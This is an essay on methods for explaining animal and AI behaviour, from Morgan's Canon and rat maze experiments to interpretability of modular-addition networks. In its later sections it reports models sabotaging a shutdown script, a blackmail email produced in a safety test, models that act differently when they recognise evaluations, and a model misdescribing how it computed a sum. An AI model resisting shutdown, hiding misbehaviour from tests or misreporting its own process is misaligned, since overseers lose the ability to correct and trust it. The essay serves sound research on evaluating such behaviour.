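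The pigeons' scores on those two pairs did not differ significantly, which fits ranking better, though four birds are too few to rule out a real difference. Their lopsided results with seven pictures fitted value transfer better. Pigeons may use some of each procedure, or neither may be quite right. Either way, the calculation identifies two pairs worth testing with more birds, which could not have been found just by labelling the explanations "associative" and "cognitive".

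Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, want many more researchers to work like this. In a survey of 319 people who study animal behaviour, about 24% said they used computational models. A model of mindreading can be just as formal as a model of association, because a formal model is one that describes its mechanism exactly. Voudouris and colleagues point out that researchers often assume a formal model must describe a simple mind.

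In 2022, a team used a technique called yoking to study how cockatoos learn to open a puzzle box. The team gave different learning algorithms the same box states and actions as the bird, then compared how the algorithms learned over time. This uses far more of the data than a record of whether the bird opened the box. But the model reduces removing a metal disc, which takes careful work with beak and claws, to a single yes-or-no variable. If the bird struggles because of its grip, researchers relying on the model will attribute the difficulty to something else.

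Rival models can also fit the evidence equally well. Johanni Brea and colleagues (2023) compared two models of how jays and nutcrackers remember their hidden food. In one, the bird replays past events in its mind. In the other, it stores what it hid, where and when, and links this to states such as hunger. Both models matched the behaviour of real birds in the laboratory, so the existing experiments could not distinguish between them.

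A simulation can introduce an explanation that neither side had considered. Western scrub jays that hide food in front of another jay often come back later and move it. One explanation is that they know the onlooker saw the hiding place and may steal from it. Another is that they have learned to associate onlookers with theft. In 2012, Elske van der Vaart and colleagues simulated a bird that became stressed around onlookers and hid and moved food more often when stressed. It behaved much like real jays, without knowing what onlookers had seen or associating them with theft.

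This explanation was precise enough to test, because stress from any source should have the same effect. James Thom and Nicola Clayton tested it and rejected it in a 2013 paper, *Re-caching by Western scrub-jays cannot be attributed to stress*.

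## When explanations tie: simplicity, ancestry and training data

Thom and Clayton could reject the stress explanation for scrub jays because it predicted something that its rivals did not. Researchers often have no such prediction to test. For example, existing experiments fit both memory models that Brea and colleagues compared. A result that is equally probable under two hypotheses leaves the prior odds unchanged, so the choice depends on whatever made someone favour one beforehand.

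People who study animals have mostly based these prior odds on simplicity or shared ancestry. AI systems share no ancestors with us, but many have learned from text that people wrote, which connects them with us in a different way.

### Morgan's Canon

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, wanted experiments to replace anecdotes about clever animals. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), he wrote that we may never explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". This rule became known as Morgan's Canon. In the 1903 edition, he added that the Canon still allows a higher explanation if we have independent evidence that the animal uses higher processes. So if one experiment shows that chimpanzees know what others see, a researcher who follows the Canon can use this ability to explain other things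 chimpanzees do.

Morgan's dog Tony learned by trial and error to open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood the latch. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds* (2017), argue that the Canon makes sense only as part of this experimental approach. Morgan wanted psychologists to know the range of processes that could produce a behaviour, and to watch how it developed before choosing between them.

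Morgan denied that simplicity is a test of truth, though many people take his Canon as advice to prefer simple explanations. He pointed out that divine creation is a simpler explanation of living things than evolution, and that a sudden crack in the earth would explain the Colorado's canyon more simply than ages of erosion. He also accepted that crediting an animal with reason can be simpler than explaining its behaviour as the complex result of experience.

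Morgan's own argument was that higher faculties evolve from lower ones, so an animal may have the lower faculty without the higher one, and we should not assume the higher one without good reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fitzpatrick and Goodrich take this to mean that higher faculties will be rarer in nature, which should influence which explanation we choose. On this reading, the Canon is about how widespread a capacity is, not about simplicity.

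This is probably the best defence of the Canon, but it does not cover every case. Suppose that in a group of animals, 10% of species have neither faculty, 30% have only the lower one and 60% have both. The lower faculty is more widespread, but a species with the lower one is twice as likely to have the higher one too as to lack it. To justify applying the Canon to a particular animal, we need to know that the higher faculty is rare among animals like that one.

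In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) think philosophers have been too quick to call Morgan's reasoning fatally flawed, though they do not set out to defend the Canon itself. They identify two assumptions behind his reasoning: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty is enough to produce some behaviour, that behaviour gives us no reason to think the higher one evolved. But the higher faculty might have evolved because it helped with something else, and the animal might now use it for this behaviour too.

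### Association as a contender

Cecilia Heyes, who proposed the test with see-through barriers, thinks that Morgan failed to justify his Canon. In *Simple Minds* (Heyes, 2011), she nevertheless argues that researchers should always consider associative learning as a possible explanation, but should not prefer it by default.

Her main example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues, in which six female chimpanzees chose between tokens of two colours. One colour brought food to the chooser and a chimpanzee next door, and the other only to the chooser. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often when they had a neighbour, and chose at random when they did not. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others.

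Heyes noticed that the food was banana wrapped in paper, which rustled loudly. A chimpanzee that heard rustling just before every piece of banana might come to like the sound itself, and the shared reward produced the sound twice. The control condition didn't rule this out, because with nobody next door there was no second rustle. An experimenter could test this by playing a recording of rustling from the empty room. If chimpanzees then preferred the token that triggered the recording, kindness would not be needed to explain the original result.

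Heyes takes such explanations seriously because associative learning is so common. Researchers have found it in every major animal group where they have looked, including fish, reptiles, bees and flatworms, and it can help animals find their way. In one experiment that Heyes describes, rats learned to swim to a hidden platform marked by a ball. The experimenters then gave them the chance to learn where the platform lay relative to objects around the pool, but the rats learned very little. This effect, called blocking, is typical of associative learning. A rat that swims straight to a platform may therefore know much less about the layout of the pool than it seems to.

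The psychologist Sara Shettleworth adds that much human behaviour also comes from simple, unconscious processes that other animals share. Preferring an associative explanation of a crow's behaviour therefore does not necessarily mean setting people apart from crows.

### What counts as lower, and what counts as simple

It is often unclear which of two processes is the lower one. Researchers have drawn the line between perceiving and conceptual reasoning, between automatic responses and conscious thought, and between association and everything else. These divisions don't match, since an association can involve concepts and a person can reason unconsciously. The philosopher Mike Dacey argues that "association" is a very abstract label that many different mechanisms could fit, so the associative explanation may be several explanations rather than one. In *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive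 Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, Voudouris (2025) calls the distinction an artefact of how comparative psychologists come up with hypotheses.

Simplicity doesn't solve the problem because there are several kinds of simplicity and, as the philosophers Elliott Sober, Simon Fitzpatrick and Dacey have all pointed out, they can conflict. Suppose a chimpanzee solves a problem that people solve by causal reasoning. The explanation with the fewest mental processes is that it used association alone. But people and chimpanzees are close relatives, so the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes may be that both inherited causal reasoning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example and suggests using the Canon more selectively. If we already know that a species can learn by association, it makes sense to test that explanation before proposing something more sophisticated.

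Most researchers still value the Canon, but they disagree about what it means. In a 2021 survey, *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70% of researchers agreed that it is important for interpreting experiments. Most of those who defended it in their own words were defending a related principle, such as parsimony. Arguing for the principle directly would be clearer, since two people who appeal to the Canon may have different principles in mind.

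Irina Mikhalevich, another philosopher, objects to the argument that association should win ties because it is so widespread. If researchers always award ties to association, it will look more widespread than it is. Suppose that experiments have settled 40 of 100 disputed behaviours, 20 of them in favour of association. If researchers then attribute the other 60 to association, it will seem to explain 80 of the 100, and someone may use that figure to settle the next tie.

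The evidence that Heyes cites mostly avoids this problem because it comes from strictly controlled experiments. For example, an experiment might compare animals for which a light predicts food with animals that get the same lights and food at unrelated times. These experiments show that a species can learn by association, but they don't measure how much of its everyday behaviour comes from such learning.

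Researchers can also hold animals to too high a standard by overestimating people. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher of psychology, calls this anthropofabulation. Sceptics about mindreading objected that a chimpanzee can infer what its rival sees only from observable cues. People rely on such cues too, and we don't usually conclude that they know nothing about what others see. The obvious remedy is to give people the same test, since they may also use shortcuts.

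### The argument from ancestry

The primatologist Frans de Waal had a different idea of the simplest explanation. He argued that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the mental processes behind the behaviour are probably alike too. Otherwise, evolution must have produced the same behaviour by two different routes in a short time.

Sober analysed this argument in *Anthropomorphism, Parsimony, and Common Ancestry* (2012). Suppose people produce a behaviour by some mechanism M, and chimpanzees show the same behaviour. Sober distinguished the claim that this is evidence for M in chimpanzees from the stronger claim that it makes M probable. A simple model, which leaves out the behaviour itself, shows why the difference matters. Let q be the probability that the last common ancestor had M, and let u be the probability that a lineage changed afterwards, either gaining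 M or losing it. If the two lineages changed independently, then

P(relative has M | people have M) = [q(1 − u)² + (1 − q)u²] / [q(1 − u) + (1 − q)u]

The top of the fraction is the probability that both species have M, and the bottom is the probability that people do. Here are three cases:

| Ancestor had M (q) | Lineage changed (u) | Relative has M, ignoring people | Relative has M, given that people do |
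|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| 1% | 5% | 5.9% | 19.5% |

In the first row, the two species are close relatives and the argument works well. In the second, the lineages have had much more time to change, so finding M in people is almost no evidence that the other species has it. In the third, the species are close relatives but their common ancestor probably lacked M. Finding M in people more than triples the probability that the relative has it, but the relative still probably lacks it. So de Waal is right that ancestry provides evidence, but it is weak for abilities that may have evolved in people after the split from chimpanzees, 6 to 8 million years ago.

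Morgan made a related point by imagining a chronometer, a precise spring-driven clock, that could think. If it looked inside other chronometers and found the same works, it could reasonably infer that they had minds like its own. But if it opened a kitchen clock and found weights and a pendulum, it would have to withhold judgement. Morgan thought we are in the same position with insects, whose nervous systems are very different from ours, and he limited his book to the higher vertebrates. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025) reports, though, that he later marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer.

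Dogs and people fall somewhere in between. Their lineages separated roughly 90 million years ago, but both have the basic mammalian brain plan. Learning how people add up their own movements would give us some evidence about how dogs do it, but much weaker evidence about how desert ants do.

### Similar problems, separate origins

Homology is similarity that two species inherited from a common ancestor, and convergence is similarity that arose separately under similar pressures. The wings of birds and insects are convergent. Both have to be stiff enough to produce lift, but a bird's wing is a modified forelimb and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton. If we knew only that both animals fly, we could infer that their wings are stiff, but not whether the wings contain bones.

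Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where they hid it and when. They stop looking for worms hidden long enough to go bad, but still look for food that keeps. In experiments, cuttlefish have also learned to take account of what they ate, where, and how long ago. The lineages of jays and cuttlefish separated over 550 million years ago, so if both animals have this kind of memory, it probably evolved twice.

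Jays and cuttlefish may have faced a similar problem, because both live where the food supply varies. An animal benefits from keeping track of time if it has to choose between foods that become available or spoil at different times. Both species therefore likely keep some record of what, where and when, but they could do so in very different ways. A jay could store the time when it hid a worm, or it could have a memory that fades at a steady rate and judge how long ago it hid the worm by how much the memory has faded. We could infer little about cuttlefish from evidence that jays use one of these methods.

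Convergence is also harder to establish than it seems. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that animals and their surroundings shape each other over time, so we can't assume the problem jays face today is the one their memory evolved to solve. Researchers also seldom know what else limited an animal's evolution. With a homology, they can at least check whether the species in between also have the trait.

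### Imitating people

An LLM learns by predicting text that people wrote, so it does not really arrive at human-like behaviour separately from people, as convergence would require. Close relatives behave similarly because they inherit similar mechanisms, whereas training on human text directly makes a model's output similar to people's, whatever mechanism produces it.

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who study animal minds, called the resulting difficulty the gaming problem in *What Has Feelings?* (2023). Researchers look for signs of sentience, the capacity to have feelings, in animals, such as giving something up to avoid pain. An LLM can show such signs because its training data included people's descriptions of their feelings, so the signs are weak evidence of sentience in an LLM.

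Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported in 2009 that hermit crabs were less likely to leave their shells after small electric shocks if the shells were of a kind they preferred. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell. In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, gave LLMs a points game and told them that some choices would cause them pain. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. Unlike the crabs, the models might have been copying human descriptions of pain, because people often write about avoiding it.

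Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a similar argument about consciousness in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. A harmless hoverfly has a wasp's stripes because they fool predators, so they are not evidence of a sting. Likewise, if a machine has features because they resemble signs of consciousness in people, we cannot infer consciousness from them. Schwitzgebel and Pober would more readily attribute consciousness to aliens that behaved with equal sophistication, because the aliens would not have been imitating us. They argue only that the resemblance is poor evidence, not that a mimic cannot be conscious.

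These arguments are weaker when the question is what a system can do. Someone can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to pretend to multiply large numbers and keep getting the right answers. If a model solves problems unlike any in its training data, it has some ability to solve them, wherever that ability came from. Imitation could still explain how it solves them. For example, a model that makes the same reasoning errors as people may have a similar memory limit, or it may have learned that people's answers to such questions tend to contain those errors.

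Researchers can separate these explanations to some extent. They can use problems that people have never written about and predict the errors a limited memory would cause. They could also remove every discussion of the behaviour from a small model's training text and see whether the behaviour still appeared. If it did, that would be strong evidence against direct copying, though it is hard to remove every trace of something as common as pain.

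### Do hard tasks force similar solutions?

One reply to the worry about imitation, similar to the argument from convergence, is that some tasks may be so demanding that any system able to do them has to work in roughly the same way. Under what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, so the systems that succeed at them are likely to be more alike. Predicting what people write is a very broad task, and a model that does it well may have to keep track of many of the same things people do.

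Research on navigation has tested this idea. Rats have grid cells, brain cells that become active at regularly spaced places as the animal moves. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues trained artificial networks to do path integration and found units with similar patterns, which seemed to show that the task leads very different systems to the same solution. But Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete then trained many more networks, and reported in 2022 that most learned the task without developing the patterns, which depended on particular design choices.

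So learning to do path integration was not enough to make the networks work like a rat's brain. Defenders of the principle can reasonably reply that the task was too easy, because there are several ways to add up movements. But they then need a way to judge how hard a task is before they see whether the solutions match. Otherwise they could explain away any mismatch by saying the task was not hard enough. For LLMs, the principle makes some similarity to people more likely, but we can't use it to predict which parts of their procedures will be similar.

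### Talking apes and scheming models

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which they present as a warning. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals that the system's developers did not intend.

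The apes seemed to make remarkable progress. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned signs from American Sign Language, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. We can't tell from one story whether she combined two signs to name an unfamiliar animal or signed "water" for the water and "bird" for the bird.

Herbert Terrace, an American psychologist, hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could form sentences. When he and his colleagues studied recordings of Nim's lessons, they found that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made. Nim's sequences of signs also grew longer mostly through repetition, and did not become more complex the way a child's sentences do. Terrace and his colleagues published these findings in 1979, and many researchers lost confidence in research on ape language.

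Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in some research on scheming. These researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often omit control conditions, and lack a clear theory of what scheming is. They also use words such as "pretends" and "wants" before ruling out simpler explanations. A model may take a harmful action because it was instructed to pursue a goal at all costs, or because the situation resembles a story in which an AI rebels. Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the risk of scheming, but they want better evidence for it.

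A dispute from the same summer shows the value of a control condition. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, had reported that some models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they finished a series of tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were only confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the tasks, the sabotage stopped in their tests.

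Palisade responded with a larger set of experiments that varied the wording of the instructions. The wording mattered a lot, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had suggested, but some models still sometimes interfered when explicitly told not to. Confused priorities therefore explain some of the behaviour but probably not all of it. The remaining sabotage could come from a habit of removing obstacles to a task, which requires no wish to survive.

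The comparison with apes also has limits. A researcher can run an AI system thousands of times from the same starting point, so an anecdote about a model is much easier to check than one about Washoe. The aims of the research differ too. Terrace wanted to know whether apes had a capacity for language, and a chimpanzee that only copied its teachers did not show that capacity. Someone who runs a safety test may mainly want to know whether a model will do something harmful, and a blackmail email harms its victim even if the model copied the plot from a novel.

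The consequences of being wrong also differ. Birch has argued that when animal research affects welfare policy, scientists should set their standard of evidence partly by the harm that each kind of error would cause. By the same reasoning, a developer might take precautions against scheming on evidence that would not convince a psychologist. This seems right for precautions, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence. Researchers can recommend caution and still say that they don't know why a model acted as it did.

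### When the subject recognises the test

A further problem with AI systems is that an LLM's training data may include papers about the test it is taking, so its answers may reflect what researchers hope to find. This problem hardly arises with animals. A rat may behave oddly because a maze is strange, but it does not know what the psychologist hopes to find.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one random test and one random ordinary case, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. A human comparison group scored 0.92.

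That study asked models directly, but models also mention unprompted that they may be being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. By February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had run preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

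Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it does not have to. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI altered models' written reasoning so that it expressed more or less awareness of being in a test. They found that models took fewer covert actions when the reasoning included this awareness than when it did not.

Good behaviour can be nearly worthless as evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise tests. Suppose that a well-aligned model behaves well in 99% of tests. A misaligned one recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those and in half of the rest. It therefore behaves well in 80% + 10% = 90% of tests, so a good result has a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Ten independent good results would multiply the odds that the model is aligned by about 2.6. If the misaligned model never recognised a test, the ratio would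 be 0.99/0.50, or nearly 2, and ten good results would multiply the odds by more than 900.

Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret if the model thinks it is being tested. It might treat the situation as a game where nobody can get hurt, or do what it thinks the tester wants to see. Making tests more realistic should help with both problems, but a model that no longer mentions the test may still have recognised it.

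### Goals and errors

When a system recognises that it is being tested, it is hard to tell how it would behave elsewhere. Even if we knew how it would behave in every situation, we still couldn't work out its goals without further assumptions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

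Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number for how much the agent wants each outcome, and the planner, which includes all of the agent's errors and biases, turns those numbers into actions. We observe only the actions, so a change in the reward function can offset a change in the planner, much as Anderson's representations and processes could offset each other.

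Suppose a dog comes to a fork in a path where it can follow a deer or return to its owner, and it always follows the deer. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for the deer | Reward for the owner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the deer and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the higher reward |
| It wants its owner and always chooses badly | 0 | 1 | Take the option with the lower reward |
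| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Follow the deer |

Observing more choices will not separate the first two explanations. Suppose we offer the dog a piece of chicken as well, and it takes it. The first explanation can give the chicken a reward of 2, with the dog choosing the highest reward, and the second can give it −1, with the dog choosing the lowest. This works for any option, because the behaviour stays the same if we reverse both the order of the rewards and the planner's rule for choosing among them. The third explanation can also match every choice if we add each one to the planner's instructions.

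The second explanation is only slightly more complicated than the first, even though it sounds absurd. If we wrote both as computer programs, the second would need a few extra instructions to reverse the rewards and the choice, however long the rest of the program was.

A realistic account of the dog, such as that it wants to return to its owner but is distracted by a fresh scent, is less simple than three strange ones. Let K be the length of the shortest program that reproduces everything the dog does. Any combination of a reward and a planner that fits the dog's behavior also reproduces it, so the combination cannot be much shorter than K. The three strange combinations come very close to K. In the first, the dog wants nothing and the planner is just the shortest program. In the second, the dog wants to do exactly what it does at every moment and never makes an error. In the third, it wants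 to do anything except what it does and always fails.

The realistic account has to specify which parts of the behaviour come from goals and which from distraction. The behaviour does not contain this information, so including it will probably make the program longer. Someone who preferred the shortest program would therefore tend to choose one of the strange combinations over the realistic account.

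Evolution does not rule out a dog that always chooses badly, because such a dog will eat well if it wants to starve. Natural selection works on what the dog does, so it favours this dog as much as one that wants to eat and chooses well. Training an AI system has the same limitation if developers reward only its outputs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about the agent that we cannot get from its behaviour. We routinely assume that most people dislike pain, that someone who looks disappointed did not get what they wanted, and that people make more mistakes when tired or in a hurry. These assumptions work fairly well because we are similar to the people we make them about. With dogs, shared ancestry supports some of them. With an AI system trained on human text, a disappointed tone may be imitation, so the same assumptions need separate support.

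All the explanations predict the same behavior at the next fork, so the result does not make that behavior harder to predict. They differ on what the dog would do if it became better at getting what it wants. A dog that wants the deer would catch more deer, while one that wants its owner but gets distracted would come home more often. Developers face the same question whenever they make a system more capable, because they need to know which of its past actions were mistakes.

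## What looking inside adds

The rival explanations of why a dog always follows the deer predict the same turn at every fork, but they describe different events inside the dog. Someone who could see or change those events might be able to rule out some explanations. Neuroscientists have done something similar with rats at a fork in a maze.

### Two memories in a rat

Suppose a rat always starts at the south end of a plus-shaped maze and always finds food in the west arm. It could learn where the food is, or it could learn to turn left. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, explains that the rat behaves the same way in either case during training. To tell them apart, an experimenter starts the rat from the north. A rat that has learned the place goes west again, while one that has learned the turn goes left into the east arm.

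Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, gave rats this test on day 8 and again on day 16, with four training runs a day in between. Normal rats went to the place on day 8 but made the turn on day 16. This change doesn't show whether they had lost their memory of the place or kept it while a habit took over.

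Three minutes before each test, the researchers injected some rats with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to silence either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, a region deeper in the brain. They injected other rats with salt water.

| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

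When the caudate nucleus was silenced on day 16, the rats went back to the place. They could not have relearned it in three minutes, so their memory of it must have survived. The day 8 result suggests that the habit was still too weak to guide a rat without its hippocampus. General confusion is unlikely to explain these results, because on day 16 rats with a silenced hippocampus still made the usual turn, and those with a silenced caudate nucleus still found the place.

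Goodman cites several later studies with similar results and one that may conflict with them. Damage to brain areas that probably correspond to the hippocampus also impairs place learning but not turn learning in sharks, goldfish and turtles.

The experiment does not show that rats have a cognitive map. A rat that "learned the place" may have been heading for a familiar object outside the maze, one of the simpler explanations Bennett gives for shortcuts. Inactivating the hippocampus with lidocaine can show that a rat needs it to return to the place, but not what the hippocampus computes.

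### Changing one value and running the rest

Researchers can do much more precise experiments on AI systems than on animals or people. A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and the intermediate results, called activations, are numbers in a computer's memory. A researcher can record all of them, change any one of them and run the rest of the calculation again.

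Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect it adds the first two before adding the third. We look for a group of activations that seems to track the sum of the first two. Finding one is not enough to confirm this, because the network may compute that sum but never use it to get the answer.

To test whether the network uses it, we run the network on 5 + 9 + 4 and save those activations. Then we run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but paste in the saved activations partway through. Each hypothesis about what they hold predicts a different answer:

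| What the activations hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| The third number | 7 |
| The first number | 10 |
| The second number | 13 |
| The sum of the first two | 17 |
| The sum of all three | 18 |

If the network outputs 17, and also gives the predicted answer for many other pairs of sums, we have good evidence that these activations hold the sum of the first two numbers and that later layers use it. If it outputs 40, we have probably disrupted the network without learning much.

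Replacing some of a network's internal values with values from a real run is usually better than setting them to zero, since zeros may never have occurred there and the network could fail for that reason alone. Similarly, a dog might fail a task because its blindfold bothers it, even if it doesn't need to see. The pasted and unchanged values together are still a combination that the network might never produce by itself, so even a successful swap could use a route that is normally inactive.

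### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-known example of using internal evidence to tell two procedures apart comes from small networks trained on modular addition. Modular addition works like a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer had learned to do this by placing numbers on a circle and adding their angles.

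In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then trained similar networks on a clock with 59 numbers. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so the team could check every one. Two of the networks answered them all correctly but seemed to use different procedures, which the team called Clock and Pizza.

On an ordinary clock face, 1 o'clock is at 30 degrees and 3 o'clock is at 90 degrees. The Clock procedure adds the angles to get 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock. It has to multiply to do this, because the network stores each angle x as the pair cos x and sin x, and

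cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The Pizza procedure finds the point halfway between 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock, which is inside the circle. That point lies in the direction of 60 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 120. The procedure doesn't need to multiply the two inputs.

However, Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8. The centre has no direction, so the procedure cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, though the right answers are 8 and 10.

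A network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle, the two procedures give these scores for a + b:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, though for the pairs closest to opposite the factor is only about 0.03. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

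The two procedures predict different measurements, even though they give the same answers:

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging each input | 33% | 99% |
| How little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, from 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles left | 100% | 91% |

Pizza uses only the average of the two inputs, so a small change to either has the same effect. Clock multiplies the inputs, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

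The researchers also removed all but one circle. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for pairs a particular distance apart, as the procedure predicts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores on a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%.

Anyone who records the scores as well as the final answers can measure how the scores depend on distance without looking inside the network. So the two networks never behaved equivalently at that level of detail. Looking inside helped mainly by suggesting what to measure.

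The team's one-layer transformers also learned solutions other than Clock and Pizza. Only about a third arranged the numbers in circles, and some of those seemed to mix the two procedures.

### One algorithm or two?

Zhong and colleagues worked out what one layer of the Pizza network does by feeding it every possible input and looking at the outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the layer as a black box. Because Zhong's team had inferred the layer's mechanism from its behaviour, the many-to-one problem applied to the layer just as it does to a whole network. The later paper set out to explain how the layer computes its outputs.

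*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem from number theory. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows down the answer, and the circles together pick out one number. The team found that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, which fits this account.

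This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues. Marr's cash register can carry digits in decimal or in binary, and we can count these as two procedures or as two versions of one procedure, column addition. How many procedures the networks use depends partly on how much detail we include in describing each one.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further, denying that networks trained in the usual way use the Clock procedure at all. They downloaded the two original networks and looked at the values going into the neurons of the first layer after attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in its input. In both networks, these values formed the filled disc that you get by averaging points on a circle, so the Clock network seemed to use the Pizza procedure too.

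They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the designs behind Clock and Pizza, and compared where the networks' neurons responded most strongly. On a scale where 0 means no difference, those two designs differed by about 0.03, and every other pair differed by 0.10 to 0.29.

But when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied Zhong and colleagues' test of nudging the inputs, the same two designs differed by 0.78, compared with 0.97 to 1.35 for the other pairs. Individual networks overlapped, so the test could not always classify one correctly, but the difference between the designs is still large. They also found that some neurons in the Clock design do respond to a multiplied term. The two designs seem to differ in degree, with both relying mostly on averaging and the Clock design adding some multiplication.

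Researchers still disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are distinct. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes them as distinct solutions, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) takes Clock as the established account of Nanda's network. Largely the same people wrote the two papers that unify the procedures, so an independent check would help. It would be easy to do, because anyone can download the disputed networks and measure them again.

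### How Claude adds 36 and 59

LLMs seem to use related methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a line for overall size, and propose that the models add using a version of Clock. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a part of one model that adds on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, that part computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10.

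*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and finds two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95.

When asked how it got 95, however, the model describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method also gives 95, so no one could detect the mismatch from the answer alone.

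The team's tracing method replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation, so its account could be incomplete, but a behavioural test could check it. When the correct answer is 95, a person who forgets to carry gets 85 and would hardly ever get 105, whereas a model whose rough estimate is off could miss by ten in either direction. Finding answers that are ten too high among the model's rare errors on such sums would support the parallel-paths explanation.

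### What self-reports are worth

ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* says the mismatch arises because Claude learned to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it. This is plausible, since the model's training text contains many explanations of how to carry but no descriptions of the model's own activations. ByteByteGo also claims that the model has no access to its own procedures. One mismatch doesn't establish this, because a model could report some of its internal processes correctly and others wrongly.

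People can be wrong about themselves too. Few of Pfungst's volunteers noticed their own head movements. Researchers who study human navigation can at least check what people say. Goodman describes a test in which people collect hidden objects in a virtual maze, and walls then block their view of the surrounding landmarks. People who say they remembered a sequence of turns should still do well if they are right, but should make more mistakes if they relied on the landmarks.

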